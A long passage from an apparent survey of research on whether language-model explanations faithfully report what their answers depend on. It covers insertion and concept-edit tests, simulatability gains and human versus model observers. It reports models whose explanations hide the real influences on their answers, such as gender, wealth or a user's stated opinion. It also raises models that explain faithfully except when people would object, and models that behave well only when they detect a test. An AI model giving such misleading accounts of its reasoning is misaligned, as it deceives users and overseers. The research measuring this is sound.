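Both styles pass the first test, since each mentions both words that changed the answer. On the second test, the selective explanation has a correlation of 0.95. The explanation that lists everything mentions every word, so its mentions don't vary and the correlation is undefined, which researchers score as 0.

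The two tests also disagreed about real explanations. Siegel and colleagues tested the Llama 2 models of 2023. The largest model's explanations omitted 24% of the words that had changed an answer on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, and 29% on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations looked better by this measure, but the correlation was higher on e-SNLI, at 0.41 compared with 0.08 on ECQA. The ECQA explanations tended to repeat the question. For example, one question asked where someone might play the guitar at a birthday party. Changing "a person" to "a callous person" did not change the answer, but all six sentences of the explanation began with "A callous person".

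*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can get a perfect score on the first test even if what its explanations mention is statistically unrelated to what influenced its answers. The paper also introduces the phi-CCT, a simpler correlation that uses only whether the answer changed and therefore works for models that do not reveal their probabilities.

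Correlations also have a weakness, because they depend on how many insertions change the model's answer. Suppose a model's explanations mention 80% of the insertions that change its answer and 20% of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, the phi-CCT is 0.60. If only about 1 in 100 does, it falls to 0.15. Random insertions normally change few answers. On one dataset, only 1.4% of them changed the answer of a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. When changes are this rare, most of the insertions mentioned in a long explanation made no difference, so short explanations tend to score higher.

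To get round this, Siegel and colleagues gave each model several instructions about length, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each instruction, they recorded how often the explanations mentioned insertions that had changed the answer and how often they mentioned insertions that had not. They combined these rates into an AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. Across 75 models from 2025 or earlier, scores on all their measures rose with task accuracy, and larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family.

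Because changes are rare, the first test can also look too easy. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts both tests to images by removing one object, such as a backpack, and checking whether the model's explanations mention it. In its version of the first test, an example fails only if the answer changes and the explanations do not mention the object. If removals changed the answer for 5% of images, a model that never mentioned a removed object would still score 95%. The eight models it covers often scored close to the maximum. The correlation showed clearer differences between the models' explanations. Those written after the answer tracked the effects of the removals more closely than reasoning written before it.

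Models can learn to do well on these tests. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning an inserted word if it had changed their answer and omitting it otherwise. The models' phi-CCT rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a dataset outside the training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models only to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned this about equally well, but still did poorly at mentioning the influential words in their explanations.

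The training transferred poorly to another type of insertion. After training on random words, the Llama model improved somewhat on phrases that gave the user's opinion, but the Qwen model did not. Training on opinions did not help either model with random words. A high score for one kind of edit is therefore weak evidence about others. Other measures of faithfulness don't resolve this, because they can give conflicting results for the same explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found such conflicts when using two of these measures to select explanations.

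### Changing one concept at a time

People usually want to know whether an explanation discloses the influence of things like a job applicant's gender, and rarely whether it mentions a word like "joyous". In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

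Their method generalises this comparison. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or a patient's vital signs. It then rewrites the question several times, each time replacing or removing one concept and keeping the rest. The model under test answers the original and every rewritten version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept is the average difference this makes to the distribution of answers:

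CE = average over the edits of Σ P_edit(y) × ln(P_edit(y) / P_original(y))

The sum over the possible answers y is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model chooses option A in 80% of runs on the original question and 50% after an edit, and option B in the other runs, the effect of that edit is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22.

The helper model also reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as an influence on the answer. Matton and colleagues call this rate the explanation-implied effect, or EE. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two quantities across its concepts:

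faithfulness = corr(CE, EE)

Fifty answers per version and a handful of concepts per question give noisy estimates, so the researchers used a statistical model that pools information across the dataset. It assumes, for instance, that if gender has a large effect on the answers to one hiring question, it probably has a large effect on the answers to others, though not necessarily in the same direction.

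Unlike the insertion tests, their version of this method scores the explanations of the original question, which are the ones a user would read.

They tested three models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
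| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much for us to be confident of the ranking, but the individual questions are more revealing. In one, a low-income man at a bake sale asked for help with measurements while a rich man, who was also helping, checked the oven. The question was who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of what the men were doing. But when the question was edited to remove the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man asking for help. The explanations never cited wealth, which had an effect of 0.64, but always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. The researchers suspect that safety training had trained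 the model to avoid judging people when a question mentioned their social identity.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, although its explanations cited wealth only 2% of the time and wealth had an effect of 0.28. It was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when an edit made him the rich one. Its score was still high because its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had a slightly larger effect. A model's explanations can therefore score well overall while omitting the influence that matters most to a user.

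In the most striking medical case, a 19-year-old woman collapsed at cheerleading practice, called herself fat and refused hospital meals. The question asked for the best long-term treatment. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept | Causal effect | Cited in explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

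The patient's mental status had the largest effect of any concept in the question, but the explanations never cited it and always cited her vital signs, which had little effect. The faithfulness score was −0.27, but the interval ran from −0.75 to 0.22.

The vital signs may still have mattered despite their small effect. The patient's pulse and her refusal of food may each have been enough to suggest an eating disorder, just as the raise and the repayment were each enough for approval in the loan example. Matton and colleagues accept that their method can mishandle related concepts and suggest changing several at once. The large effect may also have another cause. The sentence that describes the patient as alert and oriented also says that she is anorexic, and if the helper model removed both facts, removing the second may have caused most of the change.

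### What else an edit changes

In every test in this section, we can attribute an effect to one change only if the edit changes nothing else, but the edited text may differ in several ways. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added descriptions such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to medical exam questions, and the answers of six models changed in 20% of 5,400 comparisons. But the software used 45 as the default age, even when the question was about a newborn. Some answers may therefore have changed for reasons unrelated to race or sex, and the researchers call the test "a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention".

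Inserting a single word can affect a model's answer indirectly. In an example from Siegel and colleagues' 2025 paper, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to say whether the man was outdoors. Changing "the building" to "the greyish building" changed Qwen 2.5 72B's prediction from 99.8% "neutral" to 94% "entailment". The model explained that sweeping the ground implied that the man was outdoors.

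Under this test, the explanation is unfaithful because it does not mention "greyish". But the colour of the building is hardly a reason to think that the man was outdoors. The extra word may have led the model to give more weight to the sweeping, in which case the explanation correctly named what the model relied on. Atanasova and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that an explanation should still point to the edit, since inserting it changed the answer. They also guessed that such indirect effects were rare. Their reply is reasonable if the question is why the answer changed, but less convincing if the question is what supported the new answer.

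Researchers can measure some of these side effects by making a similar edit with irrelevant content. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had language models choose between several candidates and say what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film and said that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence mentioning the death, the model switched to that film. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

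In one group of three models, the two sentences often had the same effect, but when only one changed the model's choice, it was the relevant sentence 3.6 times as often as the unrelated one. The difference was not statistically significant in a second group of models, or when the first group had six candidates instead of four. Rastogi's strongest result was that an unrelated sentence changed the choice more often in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. Without that comparison, we might attribute an effect to an edit's content when it came from the edit's position.

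The study of images used a similar control, putting each picture through the same editing software with an instruction to preserve everything. Removing an object shifted the answers more than this control edit did, so flaws introduced by the software cannot explain the whole effect.

Unnatural inputs are a further problem, because a model's reaction to nonsense may be poor evidence of its usual behaviour. Siegel and colleagues had another language model rate how natural their random insertions were and at first kept the top 20%. Many of these still read very oddly, so in their later work they kept only the top 5%.

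*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* shows that the way a tester changes the input can affect the result. The 2024 paper compares methods that score each input word by its importance, ranking them by how many of the top words a tester has to replace to change the model's answer. For a model fine-tuned on the task, the ranking was much the same whether the tester deleted words, masked them or had another model write fluent replacements. For a general-purpose model without this fine-tuning, only the rankings based on fluent replacements from different sources agreed with each other. Fluent rewriting, which Matton and colleagues also used, is therefore probably the better choice, but the helper model can more easily change parts of the input that should stay the same.

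### Behaviour and internal computation

Even if every edit were perfect, we would learn exactly how a model's answers depend on its input, but not how it computes them. One lender's program might subtract half of the applicant's debt from her income and compare the result with 30. Another might double her income, subtract her debt and compare the result with 60. The two programs make the same decision for every applicant, so no test that only changes inputs can distinguish them. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness assume that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning process, which is false for these two programs.

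Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure only self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs agree with one another. Siegel and colleagues replied that if an edit changes a model's output, the model's reasoning does depend on the edited feature in that context. They added that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test. One method that searched a model's internal activations for signs of what it "knows" picked up unrelated features in many cases.

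Much of this dispute is about whether "the model's own reasoning" means the steps of the computation or what the answer depends on. These tests can establish a good deal about what the answer depends on, but none can confirm that an explanation describes the steps. The insertion test can show that a particular explanation left out something that made a difference. The correlation tests can show that a model's explanations carry information about which words matter, but only on average, so they cannot confirm that any single explanation is accurate. The concept test can identify which facts a model's explanations of a particular question omit or overstate, provided that the edits are clean and the facts are not redundant. For someone refused a loan, what usually matters is what the decision depended on. An explanation that was right about this would predict the two lending programs' decisions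 equally well, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same standard to language models.

An answer's dependence on the input is harder to establish when the model has an incentive to hide it. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense questions, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably ones that people would accept, so faithful explanations are also convincing. They warn that good results on these questions may overestimate faithfulness in cases of bias or deception. Training a model on both faithfulness scores and human approval could make the overestimate worse, because the model might learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would object to its reasons.

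## Fidelity as help in predicting the model

Suppose the lender's model has refused our applicant, and we have to guess what it will decide about her neighbour, who has an income of 50 and a debt of 50. If we know only about the refusal, we might guess that 10 more in income is enough for approval. If we have also read that the model subtracts half of the debt from the income and requires at least 30, we can work out that the neighbour scores 25 and correctly predict another refusal.

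Simulatability is how well an observer with an explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues developed a version for language models, called counterfactual simulatability, in which the observer predicts the model's answers to altered versions of the original question. As Kim, Mun and colleagues explain in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), this approach distinguishes precision (whether the predictions an explanation implies are correct) from generality (how much of the model's behaviour it covers). For example, the explanation "with a debt of 30, you need an income of 45" has perfect precision for our lender but little generality, because it implies nothing about applicants with other debts.

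Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only for observers who had the explanation. But observers can often predict a model without one. Anybody would expect the lender to refuse our applicant if her income were 20 instead of 40, so a correct prediction in that case doesn't show that the explanation helped. We also need to know how well the same observer would have done without the explanation.

### The gain over a baseline

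*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which shares two authors with Mayne and colleagues' study of minimal edits, compares two predictions for every altered question. For the first, the observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question. For the second, the observer also sees the model's explanation. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain, and dividing it by the largest gain possible gives the normalised version:

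normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, it gains 0.08 out of a possible 0.30 and closes about 27% of the gap. The same gain would close 80% of the gap if accuracy started at 0.90. A score of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it makes predictions worse. The score becomes erratic when the baseline is very high. At a baseline of 0.95, one percentage point of accuracy changes the score by 0.20.

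The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families in January 2026. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about people in six well-known datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign, and explained its answers. A seventh dataset consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models, including four of the 18, acted as the observers.

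For six of the datasets, the altered question described another person from the same dataset who differed from the first in at most two features. This avoids the impossible cases that can arise when a tester changes one concept at a time, such as a breast cancer patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. It also keeps the second person similar enough to the first for the explanation to be relevant. There were 1,000 pairs from each of the seven datasets.

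Explanations improved the predictions for every model, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

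Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but larger models had no clear advantage beyond a few billion parameters. The subject mattered more than size, as explanations closed 43% of the gap on a diabetes dataset and only 6% on the moral dilemmas, averaged over the models. On the dilemmas, some explanations made predictions worse, with a score of −30% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

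Part of the gain has little to do with the reasons in the explanations. Without an explanation, the observers predicted a change in the model's answer too often. Among the pairs where the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the observer. With the explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer seem less likely to change, whether or not it gave the right reasons.

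### When the explanation points the wrong way

In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes had failed. If it continued ahead, it would hit a barrier and kill its passengers, two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerved, it would kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, explaining that a car should not actively steer into people. When the researchers swapped only the genders, both models chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Anyone who had relied on the stated principle would have predicted that the models would continue ahead in this version too.

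The paper calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, including 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. But an explanation can meet this definition even if all five observers would have predicted wrongly without it, so the figures may overstate how often explanations caused the errors.

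Each model also answered each question only once, so some surprising changes could be due to chance. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers ran two of the models repeatedly. An observer who always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would close 78% of the gap, whereas the model's explanations closed 36%. Random variation therefore accounts for some of the shortfall but leaves a large part unexplained.

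### Explanations borrowed from another model

The researchers tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped, regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in an entry-level job would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation gave most weight to her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised that her pay and position were low for her age and degree. The altered question described a woman with more education who had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude that she would leave. All five observers predicted both answers correctly when they had the explanation from the model in question, and got both wrong when they had the other model's.

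In all five families, the models' own explanations helped more than borrowed ones, but borrowed explanations gave between 88% and 95% of the same benefit. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap and borrowed ones 31.7%. For Gemma, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%. With baseline accuracy a little above 70%, the advantage of a model's own explanation is roughly 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

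The paper attributes this advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Some of the advantage could come from the private reasoning that many of these models write before they answer, but Gemma doesn't write any and still had an advantage. The advantage may also arise without a model inspecting its own computation. If a model has learned to associate short tenure with resignation, that association can shape both its predictions and its explanations. The explanations would still give information about what its answers depend on.

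### Claims about behaviour in real conversations

Predictions about patients and employees are structured tasks with a short list of possible reasons. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in much less structured material, mainly real conversations between users and chatbots.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 replies contained this kind of mistake. Renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

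An automated process found thousands of such cases. It collected 30 replies to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked out odd behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of them. An agent, also using Claude Opus 4.6, then edited the prompt in various ways to find the cause and collected 30 replies to each edited version. A separate model counted how often the behaviour occurred, always using the same yes-or-no question.

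From each investigation, the researchers took up to four claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded claims with changes in between. Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim was labelled true. The false claims were also plausible, since they came from hypotheses the agent had thought worth testing. The labels come from rerunning the model, so they do not depend on whether the agent identified the cause correctly.

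The researchers also removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and effects they couldn't reproduce. The evaluation therefore favours behaviour with a clear cause, although the main results also held without these filters.

### Why reading the model's activations did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features with short labels. In earlier studies, all three had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

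An observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, its AUROC without the tools was 0.814, meaning it ranked a true claim above a false one about 81% of the time. With the tools, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. Using GPT-5.5 as the observer gave the same result, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with two of the tools than with none.

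The tools often detected both the feature and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the cause in only three. Weaker hints were common, but they mostly duplicated what the observer could read in the conversation.

Some hints were harmful. In one case, a user asked about the goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated function. The tool's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the observer concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the tool, the observer had leaned towards the right answer.

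This may also be why the tools did better in the earlier studies. A secret that researchers have trained into a model can show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it easy to spot. Here, the causes were ordinary parts of the prompt, and the task was to identify which of them mattered. Better tools might still recover this information from the activations, but the failure shows that adding an accurate description of some internal state need not make a model more predictable.

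The models' own explanations did no better. Before any special training, explanations by two Qwen models did not help any of five observers that already had the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because the tasks differ. When a patient is described by about ten features, an explanation only has to rank a few candidates, but in a long conversation the real cause may be a detail that neither the model nor its reader would mention.

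### Training models to predict and to explain

Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on the investigations. In one version, the model received its own conversation and a claim about an edit, and learned to answer yes or no. In the other, it learned to write out the causes of its behaviour and the experiments that supported them.

Training on predictions worked, even on a kind of test that the training data did not include. Users described a personal conflict, gave their own opinion of who was in the wrong and asked the model to judge. The model then had to predict whether removing the user's opinion would change its verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion changed the verdict and 9% of those where it did not.

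When the researchers instead trained the same model to explain itself, it cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had influenced its answer and 82% of those where it had not. The model had learned to mention a possible influence without learning to recognize when it was real. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, citing the opinion in 61% and 31% of them respectively.

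On new conversations, the trained explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described experiments whose actual results would have been different. A strong observer could already predict well from the conversation, so relying on a false explanation could reduce its accuracy more.

Predicting is easier than explaining, because the question names a single edit and the model only has to judge its effect. To explain its behaviour, the model has to find the cause among everything in the conversation. The training data were also better for prediction, because every yes-or-no answer came from a measurement. The explanations were an investigator's interpretations, which Karvonen and colleagues think were often partly wrong or incomplete.

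Predicting well did not require privileged access either. When the researchers trained a Llama model on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The trained models had apparently learned about themselves in the way an outsider could. This makes the small advantage that self-explanations had over borrowed ones look fragile, though it doesn't contradict it, because the two experiments tested different abilities.

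Explanations can also improve if training directly rewards them for helping an observer predict the model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added cues to questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". They rewarded a model when its written reasoning allowed an observer to predict how it would answer without the cue. If the reasoning failed, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence openly, and the researchers trained the model on the versions that passed.

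They scored the observer by combining two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the observer detects. On SNLI's sentence pairs, training raised recall from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. At a false-alarm rate of exactly 3%, G-mean would have risen from 34% to 92%. Across four datasets, gpt-oss-120b gained between 31 and 48 points (the paper's headline figure is 35). In one example, the trained model reasoned that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would answer otherwise to match the user's opinion.

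The low rate of false alarms matters because a model that attributed its answer to the cue every time would have had perfect recall and a G-mean of 0. But the improvement was largely limited to cues in favour of an answer. For cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, the G-mean of a Qwen model rose only from 53% to 57%.

With ordinary altered questions instead of cues, the observer's accuracy rose by about 2 points. Hase and Potts traced this gain by comparing the observer with a second one that saw the model's answer but not its reasoning. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI, and from 1.5 to 3 on a set of questions about justice. On two other datasets, the second observer improved as well, so training had made the model's answers easier to predict there without making its reasoning more informative.

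### Human observers

The observers in these experiments were language models, which are much cheaper than people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both language models and people. Its questions required general knowledge and some reasoning, and the altered versions changed a word, added context or reversed an assumption. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?"

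With GPT-4's explanations, the accuracy of 28 volunteers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 700 predictions in each condition, the gain in accuracy amounts to about 14 more correct answers and could easily be chance. Confidence rose far more than the change in accuracy could justify.

The volunteers' comments suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but volunteers had to guess when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. For example, one volunteer wrongly inferred GPT-4's answer about police officers from an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

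Language models seemed to benefit much more, with average gains of about 30 points for GPT-3.5 as the observer and 15 for GPT-4.1. But unlike the volunteers, they could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong answer. On questions with added context, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 60% to 82% when it was given GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, but only because it attempted 95% of the questions instead of 67%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 89% to 86%.

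A baseline is fair only if the observer has to answer both with and without the reasoning. If GPT-3.5 had flipped a coin whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy without the reasoning would have been about 77%, and most of the gain would have disappeared.

### Observers that solve the task themselves

An observer may also ignore the explanation and work out the answer for itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with text classifiers. The observers read some texts with the classifier's predictions and various kinds of explanation, then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts.

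The classifier had labelled half of the new texts wrongly, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet observers that knew only the names of the possible labels scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7), perhaps because most models mislabel some texts in the same way.

Explanations did little to help observers predict the model. They brought small improvements for three of the four observers and did not help the fourth. One task was to tell apart the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another used academic terms such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against the label. The observers' average score was 71.2% with both methods. Explanations helped most clearly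 on a dataset of emotions that are hard to distinguish, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly was less reliable.

Poché and colleagues conclude that observers relied mainly on their own knowledge of the task. Their evidence supports this but doesn't rule out that the explanations were uninformative. Either way, a high score is poor evidence of a good explanation unless we know what the observer would have scored without the explanation.

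One remedy is to replace the label names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, so that an observer can't choose a label from its meaning alone. But Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations for revealing which number stands for which label. They invented a useless explanation that gives only the real name of the predicted class, for instance "surgeon" for Class_0, and it beat every genuine method. The no-explanation baseline doesn't correct for this leak, because without examples an observer facing anonymous labels can only guess, so everything the leak reveals counts as a gain.

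These shortcuts threaten some of the positive results more than others. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the observers could use their own knowledge of heart disease in both conditions, so the gain can't come from that knowledge alone. They also saw the model's original answer both times, so an explanation couldn't help by revealing it. The baseline supports the finding that explanations help these observers, but not the further claim that they help because they come from the model itself, which rests on the much smaller difference between original and borrowed explanations.

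Hase and Potts chose ordinary altered questions on which the observer and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so an observer that solved the questions itself would mispredict the model. This makes their gain of 1 or 2 points from the reasoning more convincing than a gain that small might otherwise be.

Kim and colleagues had a similar aim in moving from familiar tables to a survival game. They trained three artificial players with different goals, such as finding diamonds or avoiding fights, so that knowing the game would not reveal how a particular player behaved. Explanations from the best existing approach led to correct predictions in 20% of tests. A system that tested its claims by running the player on edited game states, and removed the claims that failed, reached 46%. However, the test cases were based on the claims in each explanation, so a system could also raise its score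 by making safer claims.

### Whether usefulness for prediction is fidelity

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats helping people predict related cases as the defining feature of a faithful explanation. This is reasonable if fidelity concerns what an answer depends on. Knowing what the lender's decision depends on lets someone predict how it will change, and a mistaken idea of this will eventually lead them to a wrong prediction.

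But a false reason can also help an observer predict the model. Suppose married applicants usually report higher incomes. An observer who read "we refused you because you are single" would correctly predict many approvals, although the lender's model ignores marital status. Testing on existing records makes the false reason harder to detect, because features in those records tend to vary together. Changing only marital status would reveal it, so the unnatural edits that the researchers wanted to avoid still have a use.

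A true explanation can also be useless for prediction. If the observer already knows the lender's rule, restating it does not improve the observer's predictions. In one moral dilemma with equal numbers of victims, GPT-5.2 explained that it was choosing arbitrarily because the rules required a choice. That may have been accurate, but it does not help an observer predict the next answer. The researchers acknowledge that their test cannot establish whether such an explanation is faithful unless they run the model many times.

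The gain also depends on the observer. In the same study, explanations closed about 34% of the gap for Qwen3-32B but only 24% for GPT-5 mini, which predicted better without them. Whether a stated reason matches what the model relied on should not depend on the observer, so the gain is better treated as a sign of fidelity than as a measure of it. A clear gain over both no explanation and a borrowed one is good evidence that the explanations contain true information about the model, but a gain of zero may only mean that the observer didn't need them.

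We can learn more about a single explanation from a failed prediction than from an average score. GPT-5.2 cited a principle against swerving, then swerved in a new case that tested exactly that principle. If repeated runs gave the same result, we could conclude that the stated principle did not determine its choice.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that predicting the effect of an edit has little value when anyone can run the edited prompt. Explanations matter most when nobody can run the edit, for example when we want to know whether a model behaved well only because it had detected a test without saying so. Their experiments stand in for such cases, where we have little reason to trust a method that fails in experiments with answers we can check.

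## What a similarity check is asked to show

Experiments with rewritten text depend on the quality of the rewriting. Researchers can rarely read every pair of texts, so they often compare the two versions by the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings. Some use this score to measure the size of an edit, because a counterfactual should change no more than it has to. Others use it to check that a paraphrase means the same as the original, so that they can see how a model reacts to new wording alone. Researchers also use it to check that an edit kept everything except the intended change. A pair of texts that is acceptable for one of these purposes may be unacceptable for another.

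### One film review, rewritten

Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "The acting was wonderful and the film ran two hours" as positive, and we want to reverse the opinion of the acting so that the label becomes negative.

| Rewrite | Small edit? | Same meaning? | Rest kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The acting was dreadful and the film ran two hours." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The acting was dreadful and the film ran three hours." | Larger than necessary | No | No, the running time changed |
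| "The performances were superb, and the movie lasted 120 minutes." | By meaning, but not by words | Yes | Yes, but the opinion stayed too |

If changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" is enough to flip the label, a check on edit size should rank that edit above the one that also changes the running time. The paraphrase's rank depends on whether the check measures changes in wording or in meaning, because the paraphrase replaces seven of the ten words but hardly changes the meaning. A check for sameness of meaning should accept only the paraphrase. A check that everything except the opinion is preserved should accept both the "dreadful" edit and the paraphrase, and reject the edit that changes the running time. The flip test should then reject the paraphrase because it keeps the opinion.

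A similarity score measures the total change in meaning without recording which part changed. A perfect measure of overall meaning could still do all three jobs here, by ranking the paraphrase first and the edit with two changes last. But the edit "The acting was wonderful and the film ran three hours" also changes only one fact, so it may score as high as the "dreadful" edit or higher, even though it changes the running time, which should have stayed the same, and leaves in "wonderful", the word that needed to change.

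Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, write the requirement out for sentences that contain several opinions, such as "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull". To reverse only the opinion of the battery, an edit x′ has to meet two conditions:

f(x′, battery) = negative and f(x′, screen) = negative

Here f gives the sentiment towards one named feature. The first condition requires the intended change, and the second requires the opinion of the screen to stay the same. They add a minimum overall similarity as a further condition, not as a substitute for these two.

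### Why the highest score cannot be the goal

An unchanged text has the same embedding as the original, so their similarity is exactly 1. An edit that turns praise into criticism must change some of the meaning, so a good measure of meaning should give a similarity below 1.

In results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues on movie reviews, a method called CheckList had an average similarity of 0.99 but flipped only 2.6% of the classifier's predictions. GPT-4o, with the simpler FIZLE prompt, flipped 99.6% at a similarity of 0.72. Scoring high on both measures isn't necessarily the goal. BAE, which swaps individual words, flipped 79.6% at a similarity of 0.99, but it is designed to produce adversarial examples.

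*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) noted that unchanged sentences get the best scores for preserved content while failing at the task. It therefore combined the two scores:

overall = (content × style) / (content + style)

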